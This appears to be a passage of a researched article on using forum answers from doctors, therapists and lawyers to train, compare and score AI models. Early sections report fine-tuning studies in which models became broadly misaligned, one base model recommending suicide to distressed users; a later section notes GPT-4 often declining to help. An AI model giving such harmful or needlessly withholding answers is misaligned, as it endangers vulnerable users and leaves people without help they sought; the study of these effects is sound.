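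The quality of the answers mattered a lot. As the last step in making the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, so training on decent first drafts did little to reduce misconduct.

Most forum answers contain less of the reasoning that made Anthropic's dataset work. A lawyer who writes "send a written demand" gives the tenant a useful instruction but no reasoning for a model to learn from. Longer CounselChat answers that explain how to weigh a duty to a parent against one to a partner might work better, but nobody has tested this. Anthropic's dataset also concerned ethical choices, so its results give little reason to think that correct advice about antibiotics would make a model more honest.

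### Mistakes that people made themselves

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report fine-tuning GPT-4o on text written by people. One dataset held 5,039 low-quality answers to mathematics questions, and another held vulnerable code from public projects. A third held 1,876 questions and answers, on many topics, that were unusable for other reasons, such as mentioning a graph the model could not see or breaking OpenAI's content rules. The researchers compared these with good answers and secure code from similar sources.

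Several of the resulting models gave misaligned answers but had also become incoherent. Both problems appeared after only 5 to 10 training steps. Among models with little incoherence, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, whichever dataset the models were trained on.

The researchers doubt that this was the same effect as with synthetic advice. The bad datasets caused only slightly more misalignment than the good ones, and not consistently. The toxic persona pattern was not very active either. Incoherence and misalignment both fell when GPT-4o made small changes to the human answers, many of them hard to notice. The unfamiliar style of human writing may therefore have done more harm than the errors.

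Fine-tuning on harmless text can make a model worse if it already misbehaves. The version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any fine-tuning, and about half of these recommended suicide to people with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on harmless human text as much as tripled that rate, with the same kinds of misbehaviour. Anyone who plans to train a model on CounselChat, even on only its good answers, should first check how the original model responds to people in distress.

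Wang and colleagues do not rule out emergent misalignment from human data, and their experiments are an incomplete test of forum advice. Like r/AskDocs, the third dataset is missing context, but OpenAI did not select its answers for being wrong. The mathematics answers were poor, but a wrong solution to an equation doesn't endanger anyone's health. None of the datasets consisted of harmful advice from doctors, therapists or lawyers.

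### What to expect from forum data

Suppose a model can imitate either a sincere doctor, who gives wrong answers 5% of the time, or a malicious adviser, who gives them half the time. A wrong answer is 10 times as likely to come from the adviser, while a correct one is 1.9 times as likely to come from the doctor. If 5 answers out of 100 are wrong, the whole set is 1.9⁹⁵ ÷ 10⁵, or about 3 × 10²¹, times as likely to come from the doctor. The adviser becomes the more likely source only when at least 22 of the 100 answers are wrong.

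The exact figure means little, because it depends on the invented error rates and a real model can blend characters. But if OpenAI's explanation is right, the calculation shows why a few scattered mistakes should not make a model malicious. A doctor who is usually right, asks about warning signs and sends people to hospital when necessary does not write like a malicious character. Clustered mistakes are more dangerous, because if nearly all the answers about supplements are wrong, a model could learn to be a sincere doctor in general and a worse character when supplements come up.

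Broad misbehaviour therefore seems unlikely when around 5% of the answers in a dataset are wrong and the errors are scattered. The model is much more likely to learn the wrong facts and the forum habits. It is still worth testing for misbehaviour because the toxic persona pattern was more active at 5%, though that result came from synthetic errors.

Some forum datasets may contain more than a few bad answers. The safety ratings that Shi and colleagues collected for the HealthCareMagic replies are too low for a developer to assume that bad answers are rare there, although the ratings are not error rates.

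Joke replies probably deserve more attention than their number alone would justify, because they are much closer than a tired doctor's mistake to the sarcastic bad advice that OpenAI linked to misalignment. Keeping only replies from verified answerers should remove most of the jokes on r/AskDocs. A single prolific account can also do disproportionate harm, since its errors share a style that the model could learn as a cue.

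It is less clear how much the sound answers would protect a model. Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad medical advice from a mixture, then added accepted answers from Stack Exchange sites about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. The misalignment rate was 26.3%, almost the same as without those answers. When he used versions rewritten by a language model instead, the rate fell to 21.8%. He did not try human answers to medical questions, which might have worked better.

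None of these studies trained a model on wrong answers that professionals actually gave on forums and then tested it for misbehaviour on other subjects. Clinicians could pick out a few thousand wrong replies from HealthCareMagic and write a correct answer to each question. Researchers could then train models with different shares of wrong replies and test them on general questions, worded both plainly and like forum posts. Training another set of models on deliberately wrong answers to the same questions would show whether honest mistakes are any safer to train on.

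## Forum professionals as the human baseline

Developers who never train on forum answers may still use them as a human baseline for their models. Models have won most of these comparisons, but the studies don't show that models give better advice than doctors or therapists do.

### ChatGPT and the physicians of r/AskDocs

The best-known comparison tested the first public version of ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 195 exchanges from October 2022 in which a verified physician had answered a question on r/AskDocs. That December, they pasted the full text of each question into a new ChatGPT session. They used a public forum partly because ChatGPT did not meet US privacy rules for medical records, and removing identifying details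 from real patients' messages might have changed the questions.

Five health professionals on the research team rated the answers, with three judging each exchange. The researchers first removed phrases that identified the chatbot and put the two answers in random order. Each rater read the question and both answers, chose the better answer, and scored both for quality and empathy.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
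|---|---|---|
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |
| Average quality (1–5) | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Quality good or very good | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Quality less than acceptable | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Average empathy (1–5) | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |

The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of their 585 evaluations, but they did not always think the answer they preferred had better information. One person had hit their head on a metal bar while running and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs and said to go to the emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. The raters scored this reply higher for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred ChatGPT's answer, which scored twice as high for empathy.

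Length may also have influenced the preference for ChatGPT. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physicians' replies of above-median length, the preference fell to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter, to 62.0%. Even this comparison did not match the replies for length, since the longest quarter of physicians' replies started at about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168.

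In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, a collection of scientists' views for journalists, computer scientist James Davenport doubted that raters would prefer ChatGPT's answers if they were the same length as the physicians'. He also thought the raters would have been able to tell from length and style which answers were ChatGPT's. This matters because the raters co-wrote the study, which the paper acknowledges could have biased them. They also did not check the answers separately for errors.

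### Whether Reddit volunteers can stand in for doctors

Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, said in the same collection that forum replies are very different from what clinicians tell patients in care. She said a comparison with real care would probably have a different result. Davenport added that the doctors knew their answers were public, whereas ChatGPT is designed for private conversation.

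In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal that published the study, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) argued that the physicians had written in the usual style of a social network. They suggested that telling the chatbot to answer like a Reddit user would have made the results more comparable. This would have removed some of the difference in tone, but the comparison would still have been between forum answers.

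Ayers and colleagues concede much of this in their paper, noting that doctors may draw on an existing relationship with a patient and that patients also write to clinics about refills, appointments and their own test results. They sounded more confident in the Qualcomm Institute's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, a news release from their university. According to the release, team members said the exchanges reflected their clinical experience.

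They were probably right about length and tone, since doctors' replies on patient portals are also short and plain. Their experience is weaker evidence about content. A doctor who knew the person with the head injury could have checked the records for blood thinners, which make bleeding in the skull more likely. On the forum, neither the physician nor ChatGPT could see them. Nello Cristianini, another commentator, thought it fair to test both sides under the same conditions, but pointed out that working from text alone is natural for ChatGPT and not for doctors.

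Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. They took the 50 newest health questions on r/AskDocs one day in June 2025, along with the most upvoted physician reply to each. Four doctors on the research team scored all the answers on ten criteria. On each of nine of the ten criteria, at least 45% of the ratings of the physicians' replies were negative. Gemini received more than 90% positive ratings on nine criteria, and GPT-5 did on seven.

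The scoring method suits a long chatbot answer better than a quick forum reply. Raters first imagined what an expert's answer would contain, then scored each criterion by the reply's most serious flaw. The criteria included completeness, empathy and references to sources, and a volunteer who writes two correct sentences would score badly on all three. Cornelisse and colleagues state that they used the forum replies as examples of publicly available answers, not as benchmarks of physicians' performance or formal care.

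### Therapists' answers on CounselChat

For *CounselBench*, Li and colleagues took 100 CounselChat questions, five on each of 20 topics, choosing those whose answers had the most upvotes. Five professionals rated the top-voted therapist answer and three models' answers to each question. The researchers recruited these raters through the freelance site Upwork and checked their credentials.

| | Therapists | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 |
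|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 4.29 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 2.72 | 3.37 | 2.76 | 4.22 |
| Specificity (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.46 | 3.50 | 4.63 |
| Factual consistency (1–4) | 2.92 | 3.53 | 3.52 | 3.70 |
| Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | 2.56 | 1.78 | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| Flagged for medical advice | 17% | 7% | 8% | 14% |

The therapists came last on every measure, though they nearly matched Gemini on empathy. The models also differed a lot in overall quality, with Llama further ahead of GPT-4 than GPT-4 was ahead of the therapists.

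The forum setting does not account for all of the therapists' low scores. Toxicity here includes dismissive and stigmatising language, and 36.1% of the therapists' low-rated answers drew complaints about tone. A therapist who can reply only once and has no records can still avoid sounding dismissive. The raters also agreed fairly closely. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, was 0.82 for overall quality and 0.72 for toxicity.

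Choosing answers by upvotes probably does not explain the result either. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) sampled 90 CounselChat questions and picked a therapist's answer at random when there were several. It paired each therapist's answer with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists, found the models' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive.

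Even so, 74% of the participants said they would rather see a human therapist if they needed support. Both groups also struggled to tell which answers came from a model, so an obvious machine style probably did not determine the ratings. The study cannot show which source is safer, because the researchers first checked that none of the answers contained harmful content.

The instructions to the model can make such comparisons more equal. *CARE-MH* (2026), a project to make mental health evaluations more comparable, includes questions from *CounselBench*. Its prompt tells the model to act as a professional therapist online and to write one reply, assuming no further interaction. By contrast, Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the post.

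### Why raters flagged licensed therapists

*CounselBench* got the therapists' 17% for medical advice by asking raters whether each answer contained therapeutic or diagnostic guidance that only licensed professionals should give. Taken literally, this criterion would not count therapeutic guidance from CounselChat's licensed therapists, but the raters did not know who had written each answer, so they could judge only the text.

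The 17% figure is the average share of raters who flagged a therapist's answer, leaving out those who were unsure. It does not mean the raters agreed that 17 out of 100 answers were bad.

Suppose a therapist writes, "When the panic starts, name five things you can see." One rater might flag this because unqualified people should not teach therapy techniques, an objection that does not apply to a licensed therapist. Another might flag it because nobody should recommend a technique to a person they have not assessed. This objection applies to both the therapist and the models, since none of them had assessed anyone. In comments on the models' answers, raters said that techniques such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness need tailoring and oversight, which suggests that the second reason was common. If the therapist had named a drug, either objection would have been reasonable, because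 most therapists are not allowed to prescribe.

Raters who use the flag are therefore judging a public answer by a norm from therapy practice, that assessment comes before treatment. A forum therapist can meet that norm only by staying general or referring the person elsewhere. Using the flag on therapy transcripts would cause the opposite problem. A therapist who teaches a breathing exercise in the sixth session is doing their job, but a rater who saw only the instructions for the exercise might flag them.

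A model may get few flags because its answers offer little help. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of flags, and it often declined to help and recommended a professional instead. In a second part of the study, clinicians wrote questions meant to provoke particular faults. On the questions meant to elicit therapy techniques, GPT-5 suggested them in 85% of its answers and GPT-4 in 20%. GPT-5 may have been less careful, or just more willing to say something concrete.

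Raters also seem to have applied the rule differently. Li and colleagues divided them into four groups by how long they took and compared their ratings of the same answers. The slowest group flagged 20% and the next slowest flagged 7%.

Researchers could get a clearer result by asking two questions instead of one: whether the advice would be appropriate from a licensed therapist who has assessed the person, and whether it is safe on a public page for a reader nobody has assessed. The panic exercise would probably pass both tests. Advice to confront an abusive relative might sometimes be appropriate from that therapist but unsafe on a public page.

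### Professionals who wrote answers for a study

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recruiting professionals to write the answers. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) did this for law in *Objection Overruled!*. The subreddit r/LegalAdviceUK inspired their 18 questions, but none of the answers came from it. Three British lawyers, specialists in traffic, planning and property law, wrote the answers without pay. One was a co-author, and the researchers found the other two through personal contacts. None of them saw the answers from the model, GPT-4o, or knew how the study would use their own.

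Members of the public then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice. When they did not know the source, they gave GPT-4o 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. A second group of participants also favoured GPT-4o, by 7.08 to 6.82. Participants who knew the source rated the two about equally.

The lawyers wrote longer answers than GPT-4o, averaging 170 words against 124, so length does not explain GPT-4o's lead. GPT-4o's text was harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

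They did not assess whether the advice was accurate. In one printed example, the council has refused planning permission for a fence someone is building because of its colour and material. GPT-4o advises complying with the council. The lawyer explains that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. The lawyer's answer could let this person keep the fence. Confidence ratings cannot capture that, because most participants would not know the planning rules.

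Researchers who recruit the writers know who they are and what instructions they followed, but this does not recreate an office consultation. Schneiders and colleagues note that lawyers rarely give a client a one-paragraph summary, and that the lawyers they recruited sometimes took weeks to reply. Three people's writing styles are also a narrow basis for a claim about lawyers in general.

Even professionals recruited for a study, rather than drawn from a forum, can score lower than chatbots, at least on general questions. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, chatbots scored higher than an expert group for accuracy and completeness on general questions about weight-loss surgery, though the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that chatbots could be expected to answer correctly. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health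 providers* (2025) describes a study in which members of the public could not reliably tell GPT-4's responses to couples therapy vignettes from therapists' responses. The vignettes did not appear to include any crises.

### Patients' messages and harder questions

Results change when the question calls for a decision about a particular person. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* used a panel of patients to compare physicians' and a chatbot's responses to messages from people with cancer. On messages about patient education, the panel rated 33% of the physicians' responses and 32% of the chatbot's as mostly or fully complete.

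On messages about medical decisions, those figures were 45% for physicians and 15% for the chatbot. The panel also gave the chatbot one of the two lowest trustworthiness ratings 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians. Many r/AskDocs posts resemble the education messages, because the poster wants to know what something means or whether it is serious. A model that answers such posts well may do much worse on questions about choosing between treatments.

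The questions in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* came from health professionals, mostly physicians, who needed advice on complex drug treatment. Raters found the answers written by physicians clearly better than ChatGPT's, which were three to eight times as likely to contain factual errors. These raters looked specifically for errors, whereas Ayers and colleagues treated accuracy as one part of an overall quality score.

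A developer could also make the same chatbot look better or worse than physicians by taking the physicians' answers from a different site. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* used questions about autism from Chinese medical consultation sites. Expert raters preferred the physicians to both ChatGPT and the Chinese model ERNIE Bot, and rated the physicians' answers as more relevant, correct and useful. ChatGPT scored slightly higher only on empathy. The language, subject and site all differed from those in the r/AskDocs study, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

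Scoring a single reply can also penalise a doctor for asking questions. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, physicians often replied first with questions, while the chatbots listed possible explanations and only occasionally asked for more information. A rater who sees only the first reply will find the chatbot's more complete, even if the doctor's questions would have led to a better answer.

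### Which claims a forum baseline supports

Let M be a model's average score, F the forum professionals' score, and P the score that professionals would get for advice in practice. Then

M − P = (M − F) − (P − F)

A forum baseline measures only the difference between the model's score and that of professionals answering on a forum. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT led the forum physicians by 0.87 points for quality. That lead would disappear if doctors who knew the patient and had the records scored 0.87 points higher than the forum physicians did. In *CounselBench*, the therapists would need to score 0.66 points higher to match Gemini and 1.69 points higher to match Llama. Nobody has measured how much better professionals would do in their usual practice than on a forum, and they might even do worse on some questions, such as those where a forum volunteer has time to look something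 up.

The formula also assumes that one score can describe both kinds of advice. That is reasonable for a written reply to a patient, but less so for therapy, where much of the help comes from the exchange itself. In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, Wang and colleagues had language models play clients and rate whole sessions. Model therapists scored between human therapists in good sessions and those in poor ones on how positive and smooth the sessions felt. A claim that a model is "better than therapists" could therefore be true or false depending on which therapists the study used. A simulated client also cannot show whether a real person would recover.

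| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer the model's answers to this forum's answers | A forum baseline with raters who do not know the source |
| The model makes fewer mistakes than this forum's professionals | The same, with raters who check each answer for errors |
| The model writes better single replies than professionals do | A broad sample of professionals, writing under the same instructions as the model |
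| The model answers patients better than their own doctors do | Patients' messages, with records available to both sides |
| The model is better than therapists | Whole courses of treatment, with clients' outcomes |

The first claim is modest but can still be useful, because the forum is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise post on r/AskDocs, whatever their own doctor might have said. If anything, these studies understate what a chatbot offers that person, because they include only questions that a professional answered, and many posts get no reply.

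A report of such a comparison should name the site, explain how the researchers chose the forum answers, and give the lengths of the forum and model answers. It should also name the model and its date. Most of the models in these studies date from 2022 to 2024, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have successors. Repeating the comparisons with current models would probably widen the models' lead over forum answers, but it would provide no new information about how far forum answers fall short of the advice professionals give in practice.

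## Forum answers as the answer key

When forum answers serve as the answer key, a model loses points whenever it departs from them, even if it is right. The score therefore depends partly on how accurate and complete the forum answers are, and on how the scoring method compares them with the model's answers.

### From shared words to an LLM judge

The simplest methods count shared words. ROUGE-L, one of the most common, finds the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. The score is usually twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

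Suppose a physician wrote "You can wait until Monday". A model that answers "You can't wait until Monday" gives the opposite advice but scores 80%, because it shares four of the five words. A model that answers "It's safe to leave it for a few days" scores zero because it shares none of them, even though its advice is similar.

Length also affects the score, so a model can gain more by shortening its answers than by giving better advice. A 386-word answer that contained a physician's 62-word reply word for word would still score only 2 × 62 ÷ (62 + 386), or 28%.

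*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 1,000 MedRedQA questions. Without reference documents, all five had ROUGE-L scores between 8.5 and 9.1 out of 100. On multiple-choice medical questions, they scored between 75.7% and 86.4%. Mistral-7B did worst on multiple choice but came within 0.02 points of the top score on MedRedQA and had the highest score against iCliniq doctors' replies. Word overlap with a forum reply evidently measures very little of what a model knows about medicine.

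Developers also use it, or similar measures, on consultation sites. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, assembled 87 clinical tasks, two of which use HealthCareMagic and iCliniq exchanges. They excluded social media but accepted online consultations as real clinical text, and they used the existing references without asking clinicians to recheck them. With no examples in the prompt, the best average score on the question-answering tasks was 18.4 out of 100. Wu and colleagues interpret low scores on such tasks as a sign that models struggle to write clinical text. The scores may also be low because even another doctor could not closely reproduce one doctor's reply.

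Adding five examples to the prompt improved the overall scores of 91 of the 95 models. On HealthCareMagic, examples could help simply by showing a model how long the replies are and how the doctors greet people. A model that reproduced those replies perfectly would also reproduce their unsafe advice.

An LLM judge receives the question, the reference and the model's answer, and assesses whether the answer agrees with the reference. It can recognise the same advice in different words, but wording can still affect its verdict. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), an LLM judge and medical experts agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.649, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they disagreed, the judge tended to rely on overlap with the reference and often missed errors of context that the experts noticed.

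Clear instructions to the judge should help. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, instructs the judge not to penalise correct additions or treat every omitted detail as an error, but to lower the completeness mark if an answer omits a warning or advice to seek care that the reference contains.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect key

Suppose each question has one right answer. A model gives it with probability a, and the key contains it with probability r. If their errors are independent, and two wrong answers coincide with probability c, the model will agree with the key at a rate of

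ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)c

The first term covers questions that both get right. The second covers those on which both make the same mistake.

Suppose 80% of the forum answers are right, and when the model and the forum are both wrong, they give the same answer 25% of the time. A model that is right 80% of the time then scores 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 65%. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 76%. A perfect model would score 80%. The better of the first two models loses more points, so a real difference of 15 points shrinks to about 11.

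As long as the errors are independent, a faulty key still ranks the better model first, even though it understates every model's score. The ranking becomes harder to trust as the key gets worse. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test on hospital records, one emergency physician audited 241 reference answers and rated 44% of them fully correct. Errors in the references caused 63% of the cases in which the automatic scorer wrongly rejected a good answer. If r were 0.44, the two models in the example would score 38% and 42.5%, and a developer would need many more questions to be sure which was better.

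Those references contained mistakes that software made in reading the records, so physicians' forum replies may well be more accurate. But a developer who has not audited a sample of those replies doesn't know r.

The ranking can reverse when the model has learned the key's own errors. In this invented example, the key is right on 80 questions out of 100:

| | Key right (80 questions) | Key wrong (20 questions) | Truly right | Agrees with key |
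|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 76 right, 4 wrong | 19 right, 1 different error | 95 | 76 |
| Imitator of the forum | 72 right, 8 wrong | 3 right, 16 the key's own error, 1 different error | 75 | 88 |

The imitator scores 12 points higher, although it is right 20 points less often. It also outscores a perfect model, which would get 80. With a key like this, a model can score above 80 only by repeating some of the key's errors.

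Separating training questions from test questions does not prevent this. A fairly small group of volunteers writes most of the physician comments on r/AskDocs, so the same people probably wrote answers in both the training and test sets of MedRedQA. If many of them order scans too readily, a model trained on the first set will get credit for doing the same on the second.

The formula also assumes that an answer is either right or wrong, whereas a forum reply is often right but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that scoring 624 answers to factual questions against reference answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the key was therefore usually good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. A match is also weaker evidence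 if the model was trained on the same forum that supplied the key.

Removing the key may be worse. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used solar-cell questions with calculated answers, and the tested models got 20.4% of them right. With the correct answers available, one judge put the figure at 20.1%. Without them, two small open models used as judges put it at 48.4% and 62.1%. Because an accurate key is so valuable, it is worth finding out which forum replies are good enough to include.

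### What ThReadMed-QA measures

The most detailed test of this kind uses whole conversations from r/AskDocs. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) draws on 2,437 threads from 2015 to 2023 in which a poster asked at least two follow-up questions and verified professionals answered every one. Munnangi and Savage tested five models on 238 of these threads, which contained 948 question-and-answer pairs. Each model received the poster's questions one at a time, along with its own earlier answers. The physicians' replies averaged 62 words, and GPT-5's averaged 386.

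GPT-4o acted as the judge. It gave 1 point for an answer that matched the physician's explanation, next steps, warnings and level of urgency, and contained no factual error. An answer with one fault, such as a missing warning, got half a point. A harmful error, or a failure to address the question, got zero. The last three columns show average scores out of 100 for the first three questions in a thread:

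| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong | 1st question | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.2% | 47.5% | 11.3% | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.1% | 52.7% | 19.2% | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% | 69.7% | 11.7% | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.9% | 65.6% | 21.5% | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.2% | 72.0% | 21.7% | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 |

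GPT-5's 41% covers all 948 pairs, although the paper's discussion section presents it as the result on the first question. GPT-5's first answers averaged 75.2, and with marks of 0, a half and 1, that is possible only if at least half of them were fully correct.

The results include no score for physicians, so GPT-5's score of 41% doesn't show how often it gives good medical advice. A second physician answering the same posts would also score below 100%. If two careful physicians agreed 80% of the time on each of the four points that an answer has to match, and the points were independent, they would agree on all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

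The 80% figure is invented, and physicians who agree on the explanation probably also agree on the next steps, so a real colleague might score above 41%. But until someone scores a second physician the same way, nobody can tell how much of the missing 59% is due to errors by GPT-5.

The judge's own verdicts narrow the range a little. If they are sound, 11.3% of GPT-5's answers were wrong and 41.2% were fully right. The other 47.5% include some real failures, because a patient needs to hear about a warning sign that a physician thought worth mentioning, but they may also include differences of opinion. In the earlier example, the physician told the woman to stop taking ibuprofen and go to the ER if her stools turned black. An answer that also told her to see a doctor that week about a possible ulcer could lose half a point for being more urgent than the physician's, though many doctors would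 agree with that advice.

The physicians' short replies affect the score in both directions. A 62-word reply contains few points for a model to match, and the judge's instructions don't require an answer to cover every detail. If the physician forgot to ask about allergies, the model's score doesn't drop for omitting the question too. But the judge can't check most of GPT-5's 386 words against such a short reply, so it has to rely on its own medical knowledge for the rest.

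Some physicians also had more information than the models. Munnangi and Savage removed posts that contained only images, but in other posts they kept the text and deleted the links. A physician who followed a link to a photo of a rash could name the rash, but a model that asked to see the photo would probably lose marks.

For 449 of the 948 questions, none of the five models gave a fully correct answer. The questions may have been too hard for them, or the physicians' replies may have been unusual, incomplete or wrong. These 449 pairs would be the best place to start an audit. Two physicians could answer a sample of the questions without seeing the original replies. If they also often disagreed with the forum physicians, the answer key would explain at least some of the models' failures.

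A model used as a judge may also fail to follow the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told judges to score strictly against whatever reference they received. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 99.1% to 77.1% when the false reference was plausible, and from 98.5% to 49.8% when it was a random substitute. GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the reference, apparently because the reference conflicted with its own knowledge. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 1.3 and 2.3 points, respectively.

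A forum physician's mistake is more like the plausible substitute. A judge that sometimes overrules such mistakes may score good answers more fairly, but its score then mixes agreement with the physician and agreement with GPT-4o. A newer judge that follows the reference more closely would produce a score that is easier to interpret, but the physician's errors would count in full.

### Why the scores fall over a conversation

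All five models scored lower on follow-up questions than on first questions, and the rate of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third question. To test whether earlier mistakes caused the drop, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the physicians' replies. This did not restore the scores. GPT-5's average on the third question fell further, from 59.0 to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama also did worse, while Claude Haiku improved slightly. The researchers concluded that the scores fell mostly because follow-up questions are harder.

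That may be true, but the scoring could produce a similar decline. The judge's prompt, as printed in the paper, includes the current question, the physician's reply and the model's answer, but not the earlier conversation. Suppose GPT-5 lists the warning signs of a blood clot only in its first answer, and the physician doesn't mention them until the third reply. The judge would find them missing from GPT-5's third answer and could take off half a point, even though the patient had already read the warning signs.

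This might also help explain the result with the physicians' replies. If a physician repeats a warning from an earlier reply, a model given that earlier reply has less reason to repeat the warning.

Some follow-ups are not really questions. A poster may write "that makes sense", and the physician may helpfully add when to go to hospital. Under the judge's instructions, the model should volunteer the same information, but another good doctor might have given it earlier or added a different point.

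The conversation missing from the judge's prompt may matter more than the choice of judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied the material given to three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, and found that the material made more difference than which judge was used. Researchers could rescore ThReadMed-QA with the full conversation in the judge's prompt. They could also ask a second physician to answer the follow-ups. If that physician's scores also fell from the first question to the third, the decline would not be specific to AI.

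Munnangi and Savage caution that forum replies are not equivalent to formal clinical documentation and may vary in completeness. They recommend comparing the judge's scores with structured ratings by physicians, which would be the most direct way to find out how much the 41.2% means.

### MedScore's gold standard

*MedScore* used 300 physician replies from r/AskDocs as a "gold standard", but for a narrower purpose. The replies were chosen for clarity, completeness and variety of topics, deliberately without regard to upvotes. A Llama model then rewrote each reply in plainer and kinder language, with instructions not to add any diagnosis or treatment. The software split each rewritten answer into separate claims, about 14 on average, and checked them against several sources.

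Of the claims, 93% passed when checked against the physician's original reply, but only 63% passed against a collection of medical literature. The figure was 70% when GPT-4o checked them from its own knowledge and 95% with a specialised medical model.

The 93% shows that the rewriting stayed close to what the physician had written, not that the physician was right. The researchers recognise this and note that the physicians' replies leave things out. When a claim was wrongly rejected, the main reason was that the search had found no relevant passage, so the 63% does not mean that over a third of the claims were false.

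The physician's reply is the right answer key for checking whether a rewritten answer is faithful to the original, even if the reply contains a mistake. A developer who quoted the 93% as medical accuracy would be misusing it, because matching the physician's reply doesn't show that an answer is medically correct.

### Legal answer keys

Bhambhoria and colleagues used top-voted Law Stack Exchange answers as the answer key, but those answers may not come from lawyers. Choosing popular questions also affects what the test covers. Comments by the law students who reviewed the results suggest that some questions came from curiosity, such as whether a US president would get priority for an organ transplant. A model could answer questions like these well and still give a tenant poor advice.

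The judge compared only facts, so it gave no credit for some of the qualities that the students valued. The students generally preferred the human answers because those were direct and cited the law, whereas GPT-4's answers tended to be vague and long-winded. Under the five verdicts described earlier, a rambling answer that includes everything in the reference counts as fully consistent with it.

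The law students' new answers to the r/legaladvice questions had to be 200 to 300 characters long. In the sample entry about a tenant's notice, the lease requires notice by 31 March. The question does not name a place, but the reference answer applies Ontario's 60-day notice rule. A model that asked where the tenant lived, or explained that the answer depends on local law, could differ from the reference answer without being wrong.

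Such conflicts seem to have been rare for GPT-4, since the judge classed under 5% of its answers as factually incorrect. But the judge was also GPT-4, so it may have made some of the same errors. Legal questions should include the state or country, and the reference answer should apply that place's law as of a stated date.

### When a forum answer can serve as a key

A reference is most useful when a question has one acceptable answer. Kumar and colleagues found that references helped judges on such questions. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the gain in precision that judges got from seeing the article.

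"Can I take omeprazole with ibuprofen?" comes close to having a single correct answer, but "Should I leave my husband?" clearly does not. Most CounselChat questions are like the second, so even good answers to them are unsuitable as keys. One therapist may encourage a client to talk to her sister while another suggests keeping a diary, and both may be giving good advice.

A forum answer can reasonably serve as an answer key if the post contains everything the professional relied on and at least two other professionals in the same field reach the same conclusion without seeing the reply. The answer must also still be correct, which a developer cannot assume for a dataset that goes back to 2013. If the model under test was trained on answers from the same forum, the developer needs a key from another source, because the model would score higher by repeating any errors it shares with the key.

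In *K-QA*, Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) show how much work it takes to write an answer key from scratch. They began with about 26,000 questions from patients on K Health, an online clinic, and kept 1,212 that a doctor could answer without knowing anything else about the patient. For example, they kept a question about how genital herpes and HPV differ but excluded one about whether "this allergic reaction" could be related to the patient's age.

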